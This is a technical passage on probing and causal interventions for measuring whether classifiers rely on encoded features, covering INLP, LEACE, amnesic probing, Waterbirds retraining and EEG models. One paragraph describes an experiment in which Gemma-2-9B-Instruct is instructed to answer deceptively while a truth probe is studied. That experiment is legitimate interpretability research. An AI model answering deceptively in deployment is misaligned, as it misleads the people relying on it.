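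Swaps are harder to make in photographs. In a 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually classified the images by texture, while people usually classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks rely on texture.

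Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the swap also filled the background with the texture and carried over colours and bits of outline from the second object. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Even if these flaws were fixed, a network might classify by the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing that cue in ordinary images.

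Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture with a filter. It kept only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%.

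These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have caused a larger drop. Shuffled images are also unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may come from their unfamiliarity. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that networks depend on texture alone, but weaker evidence for ranking the cues.

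Changing one feature at a time can also miss a classifier's reliance on several features when any one of them is enough to produce the same prediction. For example, if a classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever either the background or the bird's size suggests it, changing only one of these won't change the prediction for a large bird over water.

### Reading the head's weights

A feature's contribution to a linear head's score is its weight multiplied by its activation, so the weights alone don't measure how much the classifier relies on the feature. In the toy example, the bird and the background have equal weights, but the bird's activation is ten times smaller, so the background determines every decision.

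The weights can in fact be almost anything. All four of these networks compute the same score from the same image:

| Representation | Head's weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (b, 0.1c) | (1, 1) | b + 0.1c |
| (b, c) | (1, 0.1) | b + 0.1c |
| (b, 0.01c) | (1, 10) | b + 0.1c |
| (b + 0.1c, b − 0.1c) | (1, 0) | b + 0.1c |

In the third row, the bird's weight is ten times the background's, but the bird never affects a decision. In the fourth row, neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature, so the bird has no weight of its own.

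A better measure is how much the score changes when the feature changes, which is 2 for the background and 0.2 for the bird in every row. In a real network, we can estimate this for the bird by subtracting the average representation of landbirds from that of waterbirds and applying the head's weights to the difference. The averages must come from balanced data, because if bird and background agree in 95% of images, most of the waterbirds are over water, and the estimate for the bird rises from 0.2 to 2.0.

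Averaging can also cancel out an effect that changes direction. If the score is bc, swapping the bird flips every decision, but the average score is zero for both kinds of bird.

A small change in score can also have a large effect on decisions. Suppose the score is b + s + 0.1c, where s is another feature with values +1 and −1 that is independent of the background. On balanced data the bird accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in the score. But b and s cancel in half of the images, and there the bird alone determines the decision. It is therefore worth adding the estimated change to each example's score and counting how many decisions flip.

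### Amnesic probing

Many features are hard to change in the input. For instance, a sentence can't keep its words and lose its grammar. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore erase a property from the representation instead, pass the result to the rest of the network, and see whether the network gets worse at its task.

For the erasing they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020). It works as follows:

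1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the property.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along w, replacing φ with φ − (w·φ/‖w‖²)w. The probe's score is now the same for every example.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing the most common value.

Several rounds are necessary because a property is usually encoded in many directions, and each probe finds only some of them. A probe for a property with 12 values has 12 sets of weights, so each round removes up to 12 directions.

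Elazar and colleagues added two controls. Removing any directions might harm a network, so they also removed the same number of random directions. INLP might remove other information along with the property, so they gave the correct value of the property back to the network, retrained the output layer, and checked whether performance recovered.

They tested BERT on predicting words. In the main experiment BERT could see the word in question, so its accuracy started at about 94%.

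| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | After removing random directions | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
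| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a feature that BERT encodes but doesn't use. A probe could read them with about 84% accuracy, but erasing them didn't hurt BERT's predictions. The evidence that BERT does use coarse part of speech is also convincing, since erasing it did far more damage than removing random directions.

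The result in the top row is much less convincing. Erasing the grammatical relation removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations. The random control did almost as much damage, and restoring the property recovered only part of the loss. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, INLP removed everything, and BERT's accuracy was the same as with the random control, 4.67%.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much erasing that property hurt performance. This fits their argument, but six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation. The damage also increases with the number of directions removed, without exception, from 22 to 738, so the table shouldn't be used to rank the properties by importance, and Elazar and colleagues decline to do so.

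With the word hidden, erasing the coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to replace function words with content words, predicting "rotate" for "and", as we would expect if it had lost information about parts of speech.

A property erased at one layer may still be recoverable at later layers. After Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could read it nearly as well as before. A network can rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from the other words, so it may use the property even if erasing it leaves the output unchanged.

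Counting changed decisions also measures reliance on a spurious feature, whereas looking for a drop in accuracy can miss it because erasing the feature can raise accuracy. In the toy example, erasing the background leaves a score of 0.1c, and accuracy on balanced data rises from 50% to 100%.

### Erasing in one step

INLP does so much damage because it removes directions one probe at a time, without first determining how many need to be removed. *LEACE* (2023) shows that removing far fewer is enough. It proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as the logistic loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the feature.

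In one half of the proof, the loss is convex, so replacing each representation with the average for its value of the feature never increases a linear probe's average loss. If all those averages are equal, the probe's output after the replacement is the same for every example, so the original probe can do no better than a constant.

To erase a feature, then, it is enough to make the averages equal. The paper also derives the smallest change that does this, measured by squared distance:

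r(φ) = φ − W⁺PW(φ − μ)

μ is the mean representation. W whitens the representation, as in the previous section, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened averages differ, and a two-valued feature has only one such direction. In the paper's repeat of the amnesic probing experiment with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. The layer that mattered most was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE.

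Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the two methods on three of the original properties. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words:

| What was removed | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| The property, with INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
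| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. This isn't surprising because INLP used 779 and 765 projections in a space of 768 dimensions, and that many random projections leave almost nothing. With LEACE, erasing the property did more damage than the random control for all three. BERT seems to use all three properties, but the effect of erasing the grammatical relation falls from 85 points with INLP to 7 with LEACE. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between class averages without whitening, also did more damage than the random control, with somewhat larger drops than LEACE.

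LEACE does so little damage that a researcher can apply it at every layer, which stops later layers from rebuilding the property from any remaining linear traces. *LEACE* describes erasing part-of-speech information this way in several language models. The loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69.

The results for Pythia are harder to interpret. Erasure raised the 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, but predicting each token from its frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66 bits. A model that had only lost some useful information should do at least that well. The erasure must have done some other harm, probably by giving the layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

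LEACE removes only what a linear probe can detect. In the puzzle from the section on choosing a probe, sentences with and without a country had the same average position along the food direction, so LEACE would leave that direction unchanged and the network would still detect countries.

The result also depends on whether the head stays frozen. The paper tested a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. Refitting measures what a new head could do, so measuring the existing classifier's reliance requires keeping its head frozen.

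### When the eraser removes the wrong thing

Erasing a feature with a probe assumes that the probe has found the right feature. Kumar and colleagues show that the probe may not find it, even under ideal conditions. In their setting, the concept to erase and the main task have separate coordinates, and the concept's coordinates alone are enough for a perfect probe. They prove that the probe can still put weight on the task's coordinates.

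The reason is that a probe trained on separable data settles on the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training example. Suppose the representation is (m, p), where m encodes the bird and p the background, and the classifier uses only m. The training images are of four kinds, and the unusual combinations happen to have backgrounds that are easier to recognise:

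| Image | (m, p) | Classifier's score before erasing | Score after erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird over land | (1, −3) | 1 | 2 |
| Landbird over water | (−1, 3) | −1 | −2 |
| Landbird over land | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |

A background probe that uses only p and a probe that weights m and p equally both classify every image correctly. The first has a margin of 1, and the second has a margin of √2, or about 1.41. Training produces the second probe because its margin is larger.

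Removing that probe's direction changes the classifier's score from m to (m − p)/2. The score now depends on the background, which the classifier had never used. It is zero for both of the usual combinations, so if these make up 95% of images and the classifier guesses on them, its accuracy falls from 100% to 52.5%. Someone using amnesic probing would conclude that the classifier had been relying on the background.

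Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing. Each round that finds a new direction where the representation is still nonzero also shrinks the representation, so enough rounds can destroy everything in it.

To check whether this happens in practice, they trained clean classifiers on three real text datasets and their artificial one, then used INLP to erase a feature the classifiers did not use. In MultiNLI, this feature was again negation. A correct method would have left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged. But whenever the feature was correlated with the task, INLP eventually reduced the MultiNLI classifier to guessing and brought the accuracy of both Twitter classifiers below 60%.

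Stopping the erasing early caused a different problem, because it left the classifier more sensitive to sentence length than before the erasing began. On the artificial text, with the feature and the label agreeing 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 points.

This collapse did not happen on the real datasets when the feature and the task were uncorrelated. Balanced data therefore help here too, although on the artificial text INLP eventually destroyed the task information even when the data were balanced.

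LEACE doesn't train a probe, but correlated data can cause much the same problem. If we fit it to erase the background from the toy representation (b, 0.1c), using images where bird and background agree 95% of the time, the averages for water and land differ in both coordinates, because most birds over water are waterbirds. LEACE then returns (0, 0.1(c − 0.9b)). Waterbirds now have a value of 0.01 over water and 0.19 over land, so their backgrounds can still be distinguished perfectly. The bird signal in images where bird and background agree has also shrunk to a tenth of its size, so a little noise would obscure it. On balanced data, LEACE would correctly return (0, 0.1c).

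He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the task label and the erased feature are correlated, a representation can't hide the feature from linear probes both in the whole dataset and among examples with the same label without also losing its linear information about the task.

They examined chest X-rays where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the feature to erase was a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who used the erased representations was worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. It recovers most of the task accuracy that linear classifiers lose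 under ordinary LEACE, and it leaves the feature only as predictable as the task label makes it, at least for a linear probe on the data used to fit the erasure.

### Testing the intervention itself

The objections to erasure are that it may leave some of the target feature behind or alter other features. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose measuring both problems before drawing any conclusion about the network. They train validation probes on different data from that used for the probes that guide the intervention, and balance the features in the validation data so that one feature can't be used to predict another.

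Completeness measures whether the intervention did what it was meant to do to the target feature. After a perfect erasure, the validation probe should give every value the same probability. For a feature with k values,

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × D

where D is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the probe still gives 90% to one of two values, D is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. An intervention can also try to replace the feature's value with another one. In that case completeness is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value.

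Selectivity here measures how little the validation probe's predictions for the other features change, with 1 meaning no change. It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into a reliability score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. If selectivity were used alone, an intervention that did nothing would get a perfect score.

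They tested six methods on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The target was the number of the subject, and the other feature was the number of a distracting noun, as in "the boy with the keys". At the last layer, each method's best setting gave these scores for four of the six:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
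| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | replaces the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it moves the representation to the other side of the probes' decision boundaries, whereas INLP projects it onto them. The nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, so no single method was best in every layer.

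The low completeness of the erasing methods may be partly an artefact of the validation probes, which were trained only on natural representations, where the subject is always singular or plural. A representation with no number is unlike any in their training data, so their predictions for it may be unjustifiably confident. Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation and treat it as a reason to prefer replacing a value to erasing it. Replacing "boy" with "boys" corresponds to a real sentence, but no English sentence has a subject without number.

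They also found that more reliable methods tended to have larger effects on BERT's answers, which they take as support for their score. The comparison slightly favours replacement, though. If BERT uses the subject's number, replacing it should make almost every answer wrong, while erasing it should still leave about half of them right by chance.

The selectivity scores cover only one other feature, so they would miss damage to anything else the network uses. As a broader check, Kumar and colleagues suggest running the whole procedure on a classifier that is known not to use the feature. If its decisions change, the intervention has altered something other than the feature. A second classifier, trained so that it has to use the feature, would show whether the procedure can detect reliance.

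## Comparing the two measurements

Once a researcher has set a threshold for each measurement, there are four possible outcomes, because a feature is either encoded or not and the classifier either relies on it or doesn't. The next step depends on the outcome and on whether the feature is core or spurious.

| Encoded? | Relied on? | If it is the core feature | If it is a spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
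| Yes | Yes | Nothing to repair, unless a spurious feature outweighs it | Fit a new head on balanced data |
| Yes | No | Fit a new head on balanced data | Leave this classifier alone, but take care when reusing the representation |
| No | No | Improve the representation, with more varied data or different pretraining | Nothing to repair |
| No | Yes | Check both measurements | Check both measurements |

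If the representation encodes a feature that the classifier doesn't rely on, a new head could still use it. If the feature is spurious, a head later fitted on data where it correlates with the label may use it again. If neither measurement detects the feature, we know only that this kind of probe couldn't read it and that the changes we tried didn't affect the decisions. In that case, a new head of the same kind as the probe wouldn't help, so the repair has to change φ(x).

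Positive results on both measurements don't prove that the classifier uses the part of the representation that the probe reads. The network may store the background in two places, with the probe reading one and the head using the other. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this kind of mismatch in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true, and studied a probe for truth. They split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Then they ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each feature.

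The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

The 27% figure overstates the gap. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The comparison also favored the shared features, since the researchers chose them partly because the answer was sensitive to them. Ranking by the probe's weights ignores how active each feature is, which is the same mistake as inferring reliance from the head's weights. A selection that took activity into account flipped 17.6% of answers.

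### Relied on but not decodable

If a classifier seems to rely on a feature that the probe can't detect, the probe or the reliance test is probably flawed. Simple arithmetic can show this at the last layer of a two-class classifier.

Suppose that changing the background from land to water moves 35% of decisions from "landbird" to "waterbird" and 5% the other way. The classifier then predicts "waterbird" 30 percentage points more often over water than over land. On balanced data, guessing that the background is water whenever the classifier predicts "waterbird", and land otherwise, is right 50 + 30/2 = 65% of the time. The classifier's decision comes from a linear head, so this head is also a linear probe for the background, with an error of 35%. In general, if the rates of "waterbird" predictions over water and over land differ by d, some linear probe has an error of at most (1 − d)/2.

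If the fitted probe errs 50% of the time, something has gone wrong. The probe may have had too few training examples or too strong a penalty on its weights, or the swap may have changed more than the background, for example by leaving a visible edge around the bird.

The one real exception is a last layer that contains only the product bc. The classifier then relies on the background, but d is zero because the flips in the two directions cancel out, as in the section on measuring reliance. On balanced data, no probe of any kind can recover the background from that layer. An earlier layer must still encode it, so the next step is to probe the earlier layers.

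The arithmetic doesn't apply at earlier layers, because the rest of the network isn't linear. In the object-counting networks from the first section, for example, swapping middle-layer activations changed the answer even though probes read the count from those activations poorly. But the swaps didn't transfer the exact count. When *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* copied one object's activations from an image with three objects into an image with one, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The activations apparently contained a rough signal about the count, while the probe had to name the exact number out of ten. The probe also had only 750 training images for a representation of 768 numbers, so a better-trained one might have done better.

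The same networks show how a reliance test can miss a feature the network uses. Their CLS token is a special position that gathers information for the head. A probe could read the count there with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token's activations changed the answer only when done in the final layers. The researchers tentatively suggest that the layers in between keep writing new information about the count into that position, which would overwrite the swap. So even if a swap at one layer doesn't change the answer, the network may still use the feature, because the same information may arrive by another route.

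### Taking away the background

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background agree 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
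| Agree 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Agree 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the worst group. When the backgrounds were removed, it did almost as well as a network trained on balanced data.

The network in the last row had no backgrounds to learn from during this training, but real ones still reduced its worst-group accuracy to 75.2%, about the same as the network trained on the usual 95% correlation. So a low worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a network has learned a shortcut, since unfamiliar backgrounds may be enough to lower it.

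The pattern also holds when the bird is the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to name the background instead of the bird. At a correlation of 100%, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images with the birds removed.

Removing a feature is convenient because it needs no probe, but what replaces the feature can still favor one class. In the Dominoes images, a 0 or 1 sits above a harder picture. Blacking out the digit leaves something that looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A classifier that relies on the digit could still rely on the black space. Partly for this reason, Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to the representation.

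As the first section reported, that classifier could often identify the lower picture even when the network itself scored 0% on its worst group. To test whether the network had learned about the lower picture from its training, a second network was trained only to tell 0 from 1, and a new head for the lower picture was then fitted on balanced stacked images. The new head was 92.5% accurate at telling 7 from 9, 92.1% at telling coats from dresses, and 61.4% at telling cars from trucks.

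At a correlation of 100%, the original network clearly beat this control only on the digits, where its accuracy was about 99%. On clothing it did about as well as the control, so its high accuracy there isn't evidence that it had learned anything about clothes. On vehicles it also roughly matched the control, which was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the original network beat the control on all three kinds of picture.

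### Last-layer retraining as a probe

In last-layer retraining, the new head is also a probe for the core feature, so the probing error in the worst group is 100% minus the new head's worst-group accuracy.

Comparing accuracy before and after retraining shows how much of the failure a new head can repair. Kirichenko and colleagues reported both accuracies for four datasets.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
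|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% |

On CelebA the new head removed more than three quarters of the worst-group error, which fell from 53.1% to 11.7%. On MultiNLI about three quarters of the error remained, so improving that classifier much further will probably require changing the representation.

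However, some of the remaining error may come from the probe. On Waterbirds, the new head was trained on about 500 examples, each represented by 2,048 numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy with the same representation was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

Accuracy before retraining is a poor measure of what the representation encodes. Two networks trained on Waterbirds with different settings had worst-group accuracies of 24.1% and 76.5% before retraining, and 88.0% and 89.5% after.

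Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, including a drop from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually predicts the correct label, so a head that stops using the background loses accuracy. Because of this weighting, subtracting the average from 100% doesn't give the probing error on balanced data.

Researchers had also noticed that retraining could help even when the held-out data were not balanced by group, which seemed to offer an improvement without background labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of training images shrink towards their class average while those of new images stay spread out, but their experiments didn't support this. The improvement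 depended instead on the balance of the held-out data. A new head did much better than the old one when the groups were more equal than in training, but no better when they were just as unequal.

This fits the view of retraining as a probe. A head fitted on correlated data measures a mixture of bird and background, like the badly fitted probe in the section on computing a probing error. Balancing the classes isn't enough to remove the correlation, because most of the waterbirds may still be over water.

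A retrained classifier can also keep relying on the spurious feature. *Deep Attention Reweighting* measured this on ten-class Dominoes images by replacing the lower picture with one from another image and adding up the absolute changes in the network's outputs, then doing the same for the digit. The lower picture accounted for 69.9% of the total effect before retraining and 81.6% afterwards, compared with 95.6% in a network trained without the correlation.

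Adding another layer to the head raised the share only to 83.0%, but replacing the averaging step before the head with one that learns which parts of the input to weight more heavily raised it to 95.2%. This supports the claim that averaging mixes the two pictures. Reliance is therefore worth measuring again after a repair, even if the worst-group accuracy looks good.

### Better features or a better head?

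Several training methods aim to improve performance on the worst group directly. The best known, group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, which requires a background label for every training image. Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to test whether such methods produce better representations or only better heads.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. After retraining, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90%, which eliminated group DRO's 22-point advantage. If group DRO had made the bird easier to read from the representation, the advantage should have remained, so its benefit must come mainly from giving the existing features better weights.

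On the other datasets, too, none of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once every network had a retrained head. Retraining didn't improve the best group DRO runs, except on satellite photographs, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images and the new head could adapt to that. The similar errors mean that a new linear head can get about as much from one representation as from another, though the representations may still differ.

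The two measurements can rank networks in opposite orders. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, is a common defence against spurious features. On CelebA, the network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after retraining.

### Features that the task didn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a network encodes a feature only if its task requires that feature. They trained networks on MultiNLI and probed the sentence representations for the tense of the main verb. One training set contained only pairs of sentences in the past tense, which made tense useless for the task. The other was an ordinary sample of the same size, with the tenses mixed.

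For a network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.93% after training on mixed tenses and 82.79% after training on the past tense alone. Guessing would score 50%. The two accuracies were also close when the probe predicted whether the subject was singular or plural (79.5% and 78.8%) and whether the object was (76.1% and 75.5%).

The control was imperfect because Ravichander and colleagues labelled the sentences automatically. On the probing data, the same rules matched the original tense labels only 89% of the time, so the control probably included some sentences in other tenses. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network trained on mixed tenses used tense. It does show that the probe's accuracy can't answer that, because the accuracy was the same when tense was almost useless.

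The networks started from GloVe word embeddings, which came from a separate, much larger body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead and trained on the full MultiNLI dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. For a simpler network that just adds up the word embeddings, it fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The probe's training and test sets had no target verbs in common, so it was tested on verbs it hadn't seen. Pretrained embeddings make this easier because they give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Most of what the probe detected therefore came from GloVe, not MultiNLI.

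The 61% is still above chance, and with random embeddings, whether tense varied in training again made little difference (63.8% against 63.1%). Ravichander and colleagues used artificial strings to study why a network retains information its task doesn't require. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so that it was unrelated to the answer.

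A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c, with accuracy well above chance. Larger probes weren't consistently better. When the representation was reduced from 600 units to 10, the network did its task equally well, but the probe became less accurate. The trace of the c probably remains because each letter changes the network's internal state as it reads the string, and nothing in the training removes that trace if the representation has spare capacity.

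### What was there before training

Most researchers start their Waterbirds networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so a probe may find features that the network learned before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko et al. and Izmailov et al. each checked this by fitting a new head to an ImageNet network without training the rest of it on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% and 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after the usual training. Training on Waterbirds lowered the worst-group probing error only from about 12% to 7%.

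A larger network, pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, went from 94.0% to 94.3%. Without pretraining, the standard network reached only 53.9%, even with a new head. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as the main test of how well a training method learns features.

The network that scored 94% on grey backgrounds could therefore probably recognise many birds before its training on Waterbirds began. The comparison with group DRO was also a weak test on this dataset, because both methods started from a representation that was already good.

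Pretraining doesn't explain all of the improvement from retraining, though. On CelebA, ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%, while a network trained from scratch rose from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new head. Retraining also improved the first section's small coloured-digit network, which had no pretraining either.

The remedy is to fit the same probe to the network at its initial weights and report both errors. Someone who only wants to reuse the representation can skip this, because a new head can use a feature equally well whether it was learned in training or present at initialization.

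### Sixty-three features of a brain recording

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies both measurements on a larger scale. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and specialists have designed many features to summarise it, such as the power in each frequency band. The researchers studied all 945 combinations of 63 of these features, three pretrained networks and five tasks: detecting depression, stress and seizures, and classifying seizure types and sleep stages. They trained only the head on each task, so whatever the representations encoded came from pretraining.

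They fitted a linear probe for each feature at each of a network's 12 layers, and scored it by R². To count as encoded, a feature had to meet these conditions on validation data:

- an R² of at least 0.04 at the best layer
- a lead of at least 0.01 over a probe trained on shuffled values and over one trained to predict random numbers
- a lead of at least 0.002 over the second-best layer
- for features made up of several numbers, no more than 90% of the total R² from any one of them

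The researchers then erased each encoded feature at its best layer, using a simplified form of LEACE, and ran the rest of the network with its head unchanged. They counted the classifier as relying on a feature if erasing it lowered performance on the test data by more than removing random directions did, and if the drop was statistically significant after correcting for the number of features.

| Outcome | Combinations | Share |
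|---|---|---|
| Encoded and relied on | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded but not relied on | 199 | 21.1% |
| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

"Relied on but not encoded" couldn't occur, because features that failed the first stage never reached the second.

The threshold for encoding is low, since a probe can pass while explaining only 4% of a feature's variance. Many features were far above it, and the frequency features typically had an R² between 0.7 and 0.85. The rule about the second-best layer is odd, however, because a feature that two layers encode equally well counts as not encoded. Some of the 98 features may therefore still be readable.

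The 648 is probably too high. One network appeared to rely on all 63 features when detecting seizures, while another relied on only 6 when detecting stress. Some features have correlations above 0.8 with one another, so erasing one partly erases others. If a feature is correlated with the diagnosis, erasing it also removes some information about the diagnosis, even if the classifier never used the feature. The researchers allowed for overlapping features when they added up the effects for each family of features, but not when they decided which individual features the classifier relied on.

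Random directions are also a weak control. The simplified method skips the whitening step, so it tends to remove directions in which the activations vary a lot, while a random direction usually accounts for little of the variation. Erasing a shuffled version of the feature is a fairer comparison. The researchers ran that control and also checked whether a new probe could still detect the erased feature, but neither result affected the verdict.

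When a simple classifier was given only the features that each network appeared to rely on, it recovered an average of 79.3% of the network's advantage over a classifier given random numbers. But a classifier given all 63 features did as well or better in 11 of the 15 pairs of network and task. The features clearly help to predict the diagnosis or sleep stage, but this doesn't show whether the network uses them.

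Because the test of reliance was so lenient, the 199 features that failed it are good candidates for "encoded but not relied on", at least in tasks with plenty of test data. The sleep task had 8,700 test recordings, but the seizure-type task had 105, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance there.

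## How training changes what can be read from the representation

Most classifiers learn their representation and head together, unlike the networks in the EEG study. The definition of probing error leaves out the head, but during training the head's weights help determine which features the representation encodes.

Take a classifier with labels y of +1 and −1 and a score of v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …, where the v's are the head's weights. With the logistic loss, each training example changes the parameters behind the representation in proportion to

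σ(−y × score) × y × (v₁∇φ₁(x) + v₂∇φ₂(x) + …)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and ∇φ₁(x) is the direction of parameter change that raises φ₁(x) fastest. The first factor is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, so it is close to zero for examples the classifier already gets right with confidence. The last factor contains the head's weights, so a coordinate with zero weight gets no training signal. If an easy feature is enough to classify most examples early in training, little signal therefore remains for learning a harder one.

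### Before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear probes to two image networks, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, before and after training. They used artificial pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Shape, colour and texture were uncorrelated in the probes' data.

A probe could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer even when the network's weights were random. Shape was harder, and texture harder still. In a second set of pictures, many copies of a small letter formed a large one. Probes on the untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

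Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to read, unless a probe could already read it perfectly. The other features became harder to read than in the untrained network, though probes still beat chance. A probe that reads an unused feature from a trained network may therefore be detecting information that was already present, and easier to read, before training.

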